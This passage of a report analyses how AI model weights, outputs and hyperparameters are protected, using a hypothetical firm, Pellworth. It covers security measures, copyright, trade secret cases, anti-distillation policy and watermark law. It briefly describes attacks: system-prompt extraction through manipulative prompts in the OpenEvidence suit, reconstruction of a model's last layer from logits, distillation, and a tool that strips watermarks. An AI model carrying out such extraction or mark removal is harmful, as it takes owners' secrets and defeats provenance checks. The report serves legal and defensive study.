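All these proofs come after a theft, but an owner can also help prevent one by keeping the weights encrypted on disk and in memory and letting only a secure processor decrypt them. The processor must prove that it is genuine and is running approved software before the owner's system releases the key. An administrator who copies the files then gets only encrypted data. This protects Pellworth particularly on rented servers, although attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware through physical tampering and side channels such as timing.

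Limiting how fast servers can send out data makes a model's weights slow to steal, because the weights are so large. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes. If its servers can send out only one megabyte per second, copying it would take 18 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. The same connection could carry more than 300 one-page answers every second, so customers may not notice the limit.

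The research organisation RAND ranked such defences in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the kind of attacker that each of five security levels should be able to stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal groups and insiders;
4. ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies;
5. the same agencies' top-priority operations.

Pellworth's leak came from a customer's employee who had the weights, so better security on Pellworth's servers would not have prevented it. Preventing it would have required giving that customer API access instead of the weights, or a copy that ran only on secure hardware.

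Anthropic said in May 2025 that its security measures included more than 100 controls, among them early limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The company aimed these measures at capable non-state attackers and did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state operations.

A company that sells a model's answers has to let them out, however good these defences are. The 100,000 drafts that a rival might buy to train its own model would take up roughly two gigabytes, about a thousandth of the size of V4-Pro's weights, and would leave as ordinary responses to a paying customer. Answers can also reveal settings such as a model's width, even when secure hardware hides the file that lists them. Only API restrictions and defences against distillation address these leaks.

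| Protection | Copied weights | Copied behaviour | Inferred settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated registration | Shows whose key or model is older | Helps only if the copy inherited a mark | No |
| Passport layer | Weak once the thief has some training data | No | No |
| Weight comparison | Good, until heavy retraining or pruning | No, if the copy has new weights | No |
| Comparison of internal vectors (REEF) | Useful for ranking suspects | Unproven | No |
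| Dataset inference | Yes, but may accuse innocent models | Yes, with the same risk | No |
| Proof of learning | Exact copies only | No | No |
| Secure hardware and limits on outgoing data | Makes theft harder | No | Protects files, but not what answers reveal |

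## Does the law protect weights, outputs and hyperparameters?

The law protects secret weights well against theft. It hardly protects outputs, unless whoever collected them broke a contract or lied to get them. Hyperparameters can be trade secrets, but a competitor may lawfully work them out from a product it has bought. Copyright gives little protection to any of the three.

### Copyright

Copyright protects original works by human authors, and most copyright offices refuse to protect material that AI generated on its own, as Karim (2026) explains in *Stealing the mind of a machine*. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a machine cannot be an author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. EU law has much the same effect because it requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation.

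It is doubtful that weights qualify as works under either test. People at Pellworth write the training code, which copyright protects, and choose the data and the hyperparameters. An algorithm then calculates the weights, and nobody chooses those numbers or could predict them. Pellworth could compare itself to a photographer, who owns the copyright in a picture even though a camera recorded it. It could also argue that weights are a computer program, which US law defines as instructions used in a computer to bring about a result. But Pellworth makes its choices to reduce errors rather than to express anything, and copyright excludes purely functional methods. Courts have rarely addressed the question.

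The answer also matters to developers of open-weight models, whose licences may require credit or forbid certain uses. If copyright protects the weights, anyone who copies them needs the licence. Otherwise, the licence is only a contract, and someone who got the files from a third party may never have agreed to it.

Copyright does not protect a hyperparameter value on its own. The peak learning rate of 0.0002 that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro is a fact, and the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that copyright does not cover facts. Copyright may cover the wording of a configuration file and its comments, but a rival can take the numbers and write its own file.

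If Pellworth's model drafts a contract without creative input from a person, nobody in the US owns a copyright in the draft. A customer who rewrites it can own the copyright in the changes. In the UK, however, a 1988 statute gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for creating it, although the government has considered abolishing that rule. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court also recognised a man's copyright in an AI-generated picture because he had chosen and refined the prompts and settings. It did not treat the model's developer as the author, so the ruling would help Pellworth's customers more than Pellworth. AI companies also tend to give up whatever rights they have. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign its models' output to the user.

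Pellworth therefore has little basis for a copyright claim against a rival that trains on its drafts. Karim reaches the same conclusion about distillation in general, and adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its text. He cites *Lotus v. Borland*, in which a US court held in 1995 that copyright did not protect even a program's menu structure. However, if Pellworth's lawyers wrote standard clauses that the model repeats word for word, copying those clauses might infringe, because they have human authors.

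### Patents and the EU database right

A patent protects an invention even against people who arrive at it independently. Pellworth could try to patent a new training method or a new kind of watermark, but it would have to publish how the invention works and show more than an ordinary use of machine learning. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), a US appeals court rejected patents that applied generic machine learning to scheduling live events and television broadcasts. The European Patent Office excludes mathematical methods unless they help solve a technical problem. A set of weights or a tuned learning rate is a poor candidate for a patent under either system, and publishing it would give away the secret.

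The EU also gives the maker of a database 15 years of protection for a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting its contents. A European company's collection of training contracts might qualify, but its model's weights probably would not, because a database consists of independent items that can be looked up individually, and a single weight means nothing by itself. In a 2004 dispute over lists of runners in horse races, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data does not count, which makes the right a poor fit for generated text as well. The UK kept its own version of the right after leaving the EU, and the US has no equivalent.

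### What counts as a trade secret

Trade secret law suits weights much better, because it does not require a human to have created the information. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the information must be valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, UK law and Chinese law have nearly the same requirements.

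The weights of a closed model easily meet the test of value. Hyperparameters vary more. A learning rate that anyone can calculate from Li and colleagues' published formula is hardly a secret, but a complete training recipe may be one even if each setting is unremarkable. Records of failed experiments can also qualify, since they would save a competitor from repeating them. Pellworth's drafts do not qualify once it has sold them to customers who are free to show them to anyone.

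Reasonable measures need not be perfect. Pellworth would want confidentiality agreements with its staff and with any customer who receives the weights, a record of who has access to the weights, and limits on what its API reveals. If anyone can calculate the model's width from the API's logits for a few dollars, Pellworth will struggle to convince a court that the width is secret.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that an owner can lose information to an insider and still have a case. According to the 2024 indictment, Google required badges to enter its buildings and monitored its network for unusual transfers. Ding pasted material into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

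In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). He had taken thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. In August Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

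Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

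The case concerned infrastructure, but the same rules would apply to an employee who copied weights or a training recipe. The rules are much harder to use against a company that hires people who know the secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees moved there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again after xAI amended it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. She ruled that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, and did not let xAI amend the complaint again.

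### Reverse engineering and improper means

A trade secret gives its owner no claim against someone who discovers the information fairly. The US statute excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from its list of improper means. The EU directive lets people observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. The UK applies similar rules, and China's Supreme People's Court accepts reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product. So a customer who downloads a model's weights with the provider's permission and calculates λ, as Wang and Gong did, would normally be acting lawfully unless a contract forbade it.

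Under US trade secret law, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to keep something secret, and electronic espionage. Someone who lies about their identity to open an account is therefore in a weaker legal position than an honest customer who sends the same queries.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical professionals, tried to use this rule against a competitor, Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of manipulative prompts to extract the service's system prompt. It sued for trade secret theft, breach of contract and unfair competition, and under US laws against computer fraud and bypassing protections on copyrighted works.

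Lawyers found the trade secret claim the most interesting part of OpenEvidence's case against Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). Rutledge (2025) asks whether details can still be secret if a chatbot freely provides them. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not shown that its system prompt was a trade secret, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. In OpenEvidence's favour, someone who tricks an employee into revealing a secret usually cannot use the employee's answer as a defence. But a company may not have taken reasonable measures to protect its model's instructions if it knows that users can extract them and has no safeguard beyond the model itself.

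The case ended without a judgment on that point. OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence said it would pursue the allegations in the Doximity suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It dropped the claims without prejudice, so it could bring them again. A third suit, which accused Veracity Health of violating OpenEvidence's terms of service, ended in a settlement, leaving only the Doximity suit in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

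*Compulife v. Newman* gives owners more help against mass querying. Compulife compiles life insurance rates, and anyone could get individual quotes free through its website. Its competitors hired a hacker whose program collected more than 43 million quotes, covering two postal districts. A US appeals court ruled in 2020 that a collection can be a trade secret even if each item in it is public, and that it might be improper to use a bot to take more than any person could. After a new trial, the same court upheld a finding of misappropriation in 2024 and sent a separate copyright claim back to the lower court.

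The decision does not make all automated querying improper, and it fits some attacks on AI models better than others. Compulife's competitors obtained a large part of the database that the company was keeping secret. Reconstructing a model's last layer from its logits, as Carlini and colleagues did, similarly recovers part of a secret file, while distillation yields only the model's answers and a new set of weights. *Compulife* would therefore support a claim over the last layer more directly than one over distillation, even though distillation may take far more business from the owner.

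### Terms of service and their limits

Owners can use a contract to forbid conduct that trade secret law allows, such as reverse engineering. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models and from trying to discover the underlying components of OpenAI's own models. US courts have enforced similar promises. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a software company had to pay for breaking a licence that banned reverse engineering.

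A contractual ban like this may also affect the trade secret claim. EU law lets people study a product they possess unless a valid duty limits what they may learn, so a contract can remove that permission. US law is less clear. A promise not to reverse engineer is not necessarily a promise to keep something secret, and under California's statute reverse engineering alone is not improper.

EU law also limits the ban, because someone entitled to use a copy of a computer program may observe how it works, whatever the licence provides. But Pellworth's API customers never receive a copy of the program, so they may not be able to rely on this right. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice let a company use a contract to restrict the use of data from its website that neither copyright nor the database right protected. Pellworth could make a similar argument about its drafts.

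A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If Pellworth's customers publish their contracts and a rival collects them from the web, Pellworth's terms do not apply to the rival. Distillers can also go through other companies to reach a model. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market made up of resellers called transfer stations, which get around geographic restrictions, and aggregators, which automatically obscure data about the user. Pellworth would have a claim against an intermediary that accepted its terms, but would need other grounds to sue the company that ended up with the answers.

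In the US, copyright law can also defeat a contract claim. The song lyrics site Genius suspected Google of copying its transcriptions, so it hid a watermark in them by varying the shape of the apostrophes. The pattern appeared in Google's search results, which was good evidence of copying. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2022 because it was in substance a copyright claim, which federal law does not let a company bring as a contract claim. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends, and a term against building a competing model goes further than a ban on copying.

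Enforcing the terms abroad is harder still. If Pellworth wins a judgment against a company with no assets in the US, it may have to persuade a foreign court to enforce it. Trade secret law reaches somewhat further, because the US statute covers conduct abroad if someone did part of the misappropriation in the US. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court on that basis allowed damages for a Chinese company's sales outside the US, though a winner still has to find assets to collect from.

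### Three acts against Pellworth

The rival that copied Pellworth's leaked weights faces the greatest legal risk. The customer's employee broke a duty of confidence. In the US and the EU, a company that uses a trade secret is liable if it knew, or should have known, that somebody had obtained it improperly. A rival that downloads an unnamed model and disguises it will find it hard to plead ignorance.

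Pellworth has to act fast, though. Once the weights have circulated widely, they may no longer be secret, and later users may have no reason to suspect a leak. If Pellworth responds as mildly as Mistral did to its own leak, it could be harder to argue later that the weights were still confidential.

Chinese unfair competition law can also protect a model. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court used it to rule for Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, against the operator of the camera app B612. The two companies' cartoon filters used models with nearly identical structures and weights. The court treated Douyin's model as a competitive interest that the company had earned through investment. Pellworth might be able to make the same argument without proving that its weights are a copyright work or still secret.

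A rival that buys 100,000 drafts and trains on them takes much less legal risk. Copyright probably does not protect the drafts, and they are not secret from the customer who paid for them. If the rival opened the account under its own name, Pellworth's best claim is breach of contract. Pellworth would have to show that the rival trained on the drafts and that Pellworth lost money as a result. An inherited watermark could help show the training but not the loss. If the rival used false names or stolen credentials, Pellworth can add claims for fraud or unauthorised access. It could also argue that using false names was an improper means of obtaining a trade secret, but it would first have to persuade a court that the rival had taken a secret, perhaps by comparing the drafts to Compulife's quotes.

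Calculating a model's hidden dimension, or width, from paid queries is the least risky of the three. It is reverse engineering, which the EU and US both treat as lawful by default. Pellworth's terms may forbid it, but the width is worth little on its own, so a court might award only nominal damages. Pellworth's trade secret claim is stronger if it has restricted its API. An attacker who has to send billions of queries through false accounts to estimate the width, as NightVision might require, would struggle to argue that it was readily ascertainable. But Pellworth would lose the secret as soon as an honest outsider published the width.

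### Measures against distillation in 2026

The gap in protection for outputs has led the US government to treat distillation as a national security issue. In April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which it promised to share information with AI companies, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The State Department then reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese companies (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). In July a senior official accused one of them, Moonshot AI, of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

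The main bill is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House in April. As introduced, it defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The queries used must also bypass access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or violate terms that specifically forbid using the answers for this purpose. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of the queries, the kind of evidence Anthropic has cited. The bill exempts training that complies with the owner's terms.

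The government would have 180 days to identify the attackers and those who supply them with fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish a list of attackers. Officials from several agencies would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which bars foreign organisations from receiving certain American goods and technology without a licence. The president could also freeze their property in the US.

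The bill covers only foreign attacks on closed models with American owners, so it would not help Pellworth against an American rival. It might cover hyperparameter stealing, since its opening section lists model architectures among the capabilities that need protection. A foreign company that measured a model's width to build a competing one could arguably fall within the definition.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0. The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, shows no vote yet by either full chamber. In June, Huizenga proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

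Two other proposals concern defence rather than punishment. AI companies hesitate to tell each other about suspicious accounts because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. A bipartisan bill from July would let them share more information about security threats, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Another, from October, would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

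*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), one of the companies accused of distillation, is already on the list. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

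In February the U.S. government also imposed its first sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The Act applies only to trade secret theft, so using it against someone who distills a model would raise the same difficulty as a lawsuit.

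A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but that May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

According to Zhou, a section of the Senate's version of the defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, as well as models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. If it became law, contractors would have to know where their models came from. They would face the same technical problem as an owner looking for a disguised copy, except that some of the models would have no watermark.

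### Should protection be stronger?

Supporters of stronger protection argue that distillation lets a competitor benefit from research it did not pay for. A sponsor of the October bill told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that distillation helps companies get around export controls on AI chips, because copying a model's abilities takes less computing power than developing them independently. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) also calls for policy that connects distillation with access to advanced chips.

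The best argument for government action, made in the Just Security article, is that account bans and lawsuits do very little to deter a distiller abroad, and only a government can impose penalties that outweigh the benefits of a distillation campaign. This fits the limits of contract and trade secret law. It also explains why the article prefers sanctions that the president may impose to ones that apply automatically, since the government can offer to withhold discretionary sanctions if the distiller stops.

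Sanctions would also hurt American businesses, however. The same article warns that cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and that American firms have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that such models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Sanctions on their developers could leave many businesses unsure whether they may keep using the models. Zhou reports that David Sacks, a prominent adviser to Trump on AI, sees companies' own technical defences as a reason for the government to hold off.

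Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the theft bill but wants it narrower, so that it does not discourage legitimate research or slow American innovation. The definition in the original text gives grounds for that concern, because it requires only a breach of the owner's terms, not fraud, and any foreign person who commits one counts as an "entity of concern", even in a friendly country. The Oxford-led experiments on distillation defences would fit the definition if the providers' terms forbade them and the team had no permission. The government would be very unlikely to impose sanctions on a university for them, but the university's lawyers might still advise against further experiments.

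The definition would also let each company decide, through its terms, which uses of its answers the government may punish. The answers may be neither copyrighted nor secret, and the companies selling them trained their models on other people's writing. Johnson calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". A bill limited to fraudulent credentials and evasion of access controls would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic and the US agencies described, because the distillers used false accounts and proxies. It would leave ordinary breaches of contract to the civil courts, where the owner must prove a loss.

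## Is removing a watermark unlawful, and is a watermark good evidence?

Removing a watermark from AI output is usually not unlawful in itself in the US or the EU, but it can be unlawful if it breaks a contract or helps someone infringe a copyright. China bans malicious removal by anyone. A watermark can be evidence that links a model or a text to its source. The strength of that evidence depends on how many suspect models or texts the owner tested, how often the detector is wrong, and who had the key.

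### Removing copyright information

The closest thing to a US ban on removing watermarks is section 1202 of the U.S. Code's copyright title (Title 17), which dates from 1998. It protects copyright management information, which is information conveyed with a copy of a work that identifies the work, its author or its owner, or states the terms for using it. Numbers and symbols that refer to such information also count.

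Suppose a rival runs one of Pellworth's drafts through a paraphraser and the watermark disappears. To win under section 1202, Pellworth would have to prove that:

1. the watermark was copyright management information;
2. the rival removed or altered it without permission from the copyright owner or the law;
3. the rival did this intentionally;
4. the rival knew that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement, or, in a civil case, had reasonable grounds to know it.

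Liability therefore depends on the rival's state of mind about both the removal and its effect. A rival that paraphrased the draft to match its house style may never have known about the watermark. One that ran a tool made for stripping watermarks could hardly claim ignorance, but Pellworth would still have to connect the removal to an infringement.

Two photographers failed to prove that connection in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). CoreLogic's software had stripped the metadata, including copyright information, from their pictures of houses for sale. A US appeals court ruled against them because they had no evidence that CoreLogic knew, or had reason to know, that removing the metadata would lead to infringement or hide it.

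It is uncertain whether a statistical watermark counts as copyright management information. The statute covers information in digital form and does not expressly require it to be human-readable. An image watermark whose bits encode an owner's registration number would fit the definition fairly well. A green-list watermark fits less well because it carries no message. At most it identifies the machine that produced the text, and US law does not treat a machine as an author.

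The lack of copyright in most AI output is a bigger problem for Pellworth. If nobody owns a copyright in the draft, copying it infringes nothing, so removing the watermark can't conceal an infringement. The claim is more plausible for clauses that a person wrote or rewrote. Removing a message hidden in stolen weights raises the same problem, because it is doubtful that copyright protects weights.

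Owners may try the claim anyway because a successful claimant can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation instead of proving a loss. If a court counted each of 100,000 drafts as a separate violation, the minimum would be $250 million.

Section 1202 also forbids false copyright information, which might cover spoofing, but only if the forger knows the information is false and intends to help or hide infringement. Someone who forges Pellworth's watermark on a bad contract to embarrass the company has a different aim.

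Section 1201, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, is a poor fit for watermark removal. A watermark doesn't stop anyone from reading the text, so removing it gives nobody new access. Section 1201 would fit encrypted weights or a passport layer better, but only if the weights are copyrighted.

### Laws that require marks

The EU, China and California now require AI companies to mark at least some of their models' output. These laws are meant to help people recognise AI content rather than protect the companies' property, but they affect some of the same watermarks.

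| Law | Who has duties | Does it ban removal? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms, and users who publish AI content | Yes, for everyone, if malicious | Left to other laws |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers and, from 2027, large platforms | Only by large platforms, from 2027 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

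Article 50(2) took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small or mid-sized one.

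The AI Act's marking duty falls on the company that provides the AI system, not on someone who removes the mark. After Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes the watermark. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) concludes that Meyer did not breach the Act. Edwards sees a possible contract claim, because Anthropic's terms forbid customers to bypass its protective measures. She also considers a British offence of making or supplying hacking tools, but thinks that a watermark remover probably doesn't qualify and that intent would be hard to prove.

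Anthropic also does not break the law just because someone can remove its watermark. Article 50(2) requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) commits those who signed its section on marking to give most content both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata, and very short texts are exempt. The European Commission (2026) judged the code adequate and reports that 103 organisations had signed the marking section by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

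Under the code, marks should survive ordinary processing, such as paraphrasing a text or translating it into another language and back. This is a demanding standard for text, since paraphrasing hid many of the watermarks tested in 2026. The code is weaker on removal. Signatories must forbid users from removing metadata, but the ban does not mention watermarks. They also promise not to sell or promote tools for circumventing marks. A provider of an open-source model only has to mention good practice in its documentation.

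Signatories must also offer a free detector, which could help attackers as well as the public. The code recommends limiting the rate of queries and lets companies restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators.

The marking duty may benefit owners, because far more commercial output should now carry a watermark that a rival's model could inherit. However, the best evidence of inheritance comes from green-list watermarks, whereas Edwards describes Claude's watermark as similar to Google's SynthID.

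China has the strongest rules against removal. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, forbid any organisation or person to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the required labels, or to provide tools or services for doing so. The ban on fabrication also covers spoofing. Services must put a hidden label in a file's metadata, and the measures encourage them to add watermarks. The ban could therefore protect a watermark in a generated picture, but it is unlikely to protect a trigger set or a message in a model's weights, because neither is a label on generated content.

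The measures do not define "maliciously" and leave penalties to other laws. The cases so far concern companies that failed to label content. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that in April 2026 regulators punished three platforms with inquiries, orders to correct their practices and warnings, and penalised the individuals responsible. A Chinese law article, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, criticises the measures for lacking rules on remedies and says a labelling breach is difficult to link to liability for infringement. Pellworth could report a rival that strips its labels, but might struggle to win damages.

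California's Act took effect on 2 August 2026. As passed in 2024, it applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, so Pellworth's contracts would fall outside it, although Edwards describes it as covering text too. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the marking function, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the function. From 2027, large platforms must also avoid stripping marks from the content they host, as far as technically feasible. Edwards notes that the Act contains no criminal provisions for individual developers such as Meyer.

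### What a detection proves

How strongly a watermark match suggests copying depends as much on the number of models the owner checks as on the detector's false positive rate. If Pellworth searches 10,000 unrelated models with a detector that has a 1% false positive rate, the detector will flag about 100 of them. If the search also includes one real copy and the detector finds it, only about one in 101 flagged models is a copy. A search of that size is realistic, given how many merged models are on Hugging Face.

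The same result is much stronger evidence if Pellworth tests a single rival because a leaked file or an access log already gave it reason to suspect that rival. An unrelated model would have one chance in 100 of being flagged. Pellworth should therefore tell a court how many models it tested and why it chose them. If it found the suspect by searching, it needs a much stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of one in a million, a search of 10,000 unrelated models would produce a false match about one time in 100.

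A watermark match that is almost certainly not due to chance still doesn't prove that Claude wrote the text. According to Edwards, Anthropic describes a detected watermark as a sign that Claude may have processed the text, and calls it "not fully conclusive". A person may have written the text and asked Claude to edit it. The watermark also doesn't show who gave the instructions or what they intended. It doesn't show whether a rival copied Pellworth's weights, bought its drafts or found them online, and each of those would lead to a different legal claim.

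A missing watermark proves little, because ordinary editing can remove one. Edwards expects lawyers to use the existence of removal tools to cast doubt on watermarks in general, but she thinks evidence that someone used such a tool would be close to conclusive proof of wrongdoing. If Pellworth found a removal attack in a rival's records, that might help it prove the rival knew its model was stolen, which matters in a trade secret case.

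### What a court would ask

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear expert evidence. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the judge can consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it. A watermark detector should be easier to assess than some older forensic methods, because researchers can run it thousands of times on material of known origin.

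Custody of the key matters because anyone who has it can forge the watermark. If Pellworth's evidence is a contract that the rival supposedly generated, the rival could suggest that a Pellworth employee with the key wrote it. Pellworth can avoid much of this doubt by having a neutral expert buy new drafts from the rival's service. It would also need a dated commitment to show that it fixed the key before examining the suspect model.

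The EU code by Bontcheva and colleagues could help document a watermark detection. It requires signatories to provide, on request, a digitally signed detection result with a timestamp, an identifier for the detector, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. If someone later changes the file, the hash will no longer match. The signed result shows which file the detector examined and when, but not whether the detector was right.

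To judge that, a court would need error rates for material like the evidence in the case, which for Pellworth means contracts. The code requires signatories to measure errors on content of varied length and meaning, including content from other sources, but does not set a maximum error rate. A defendant could also point out that the code lets signatories restrict access to text detectors because the detectors may give misleading results.

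A court would want independent tests because the owner usually designs the watermark, runs the detector and benefits from a match. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories to the code test their systems against their own benchmarks and need not involve outside experts. In a lawsuit, a neutral expert could guard against false ownership claims by testing the suspect model alongside several independently trained models, without knowing which was which. The expert would need the watermark key, so the court would have to keep it confidential.

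It is unclear whether any court has used a watermark to decide who owns a model. The Douyin ruling rested on the similarity of the two models, and the watermark in the Genius case was in song lyrics rather than a model.
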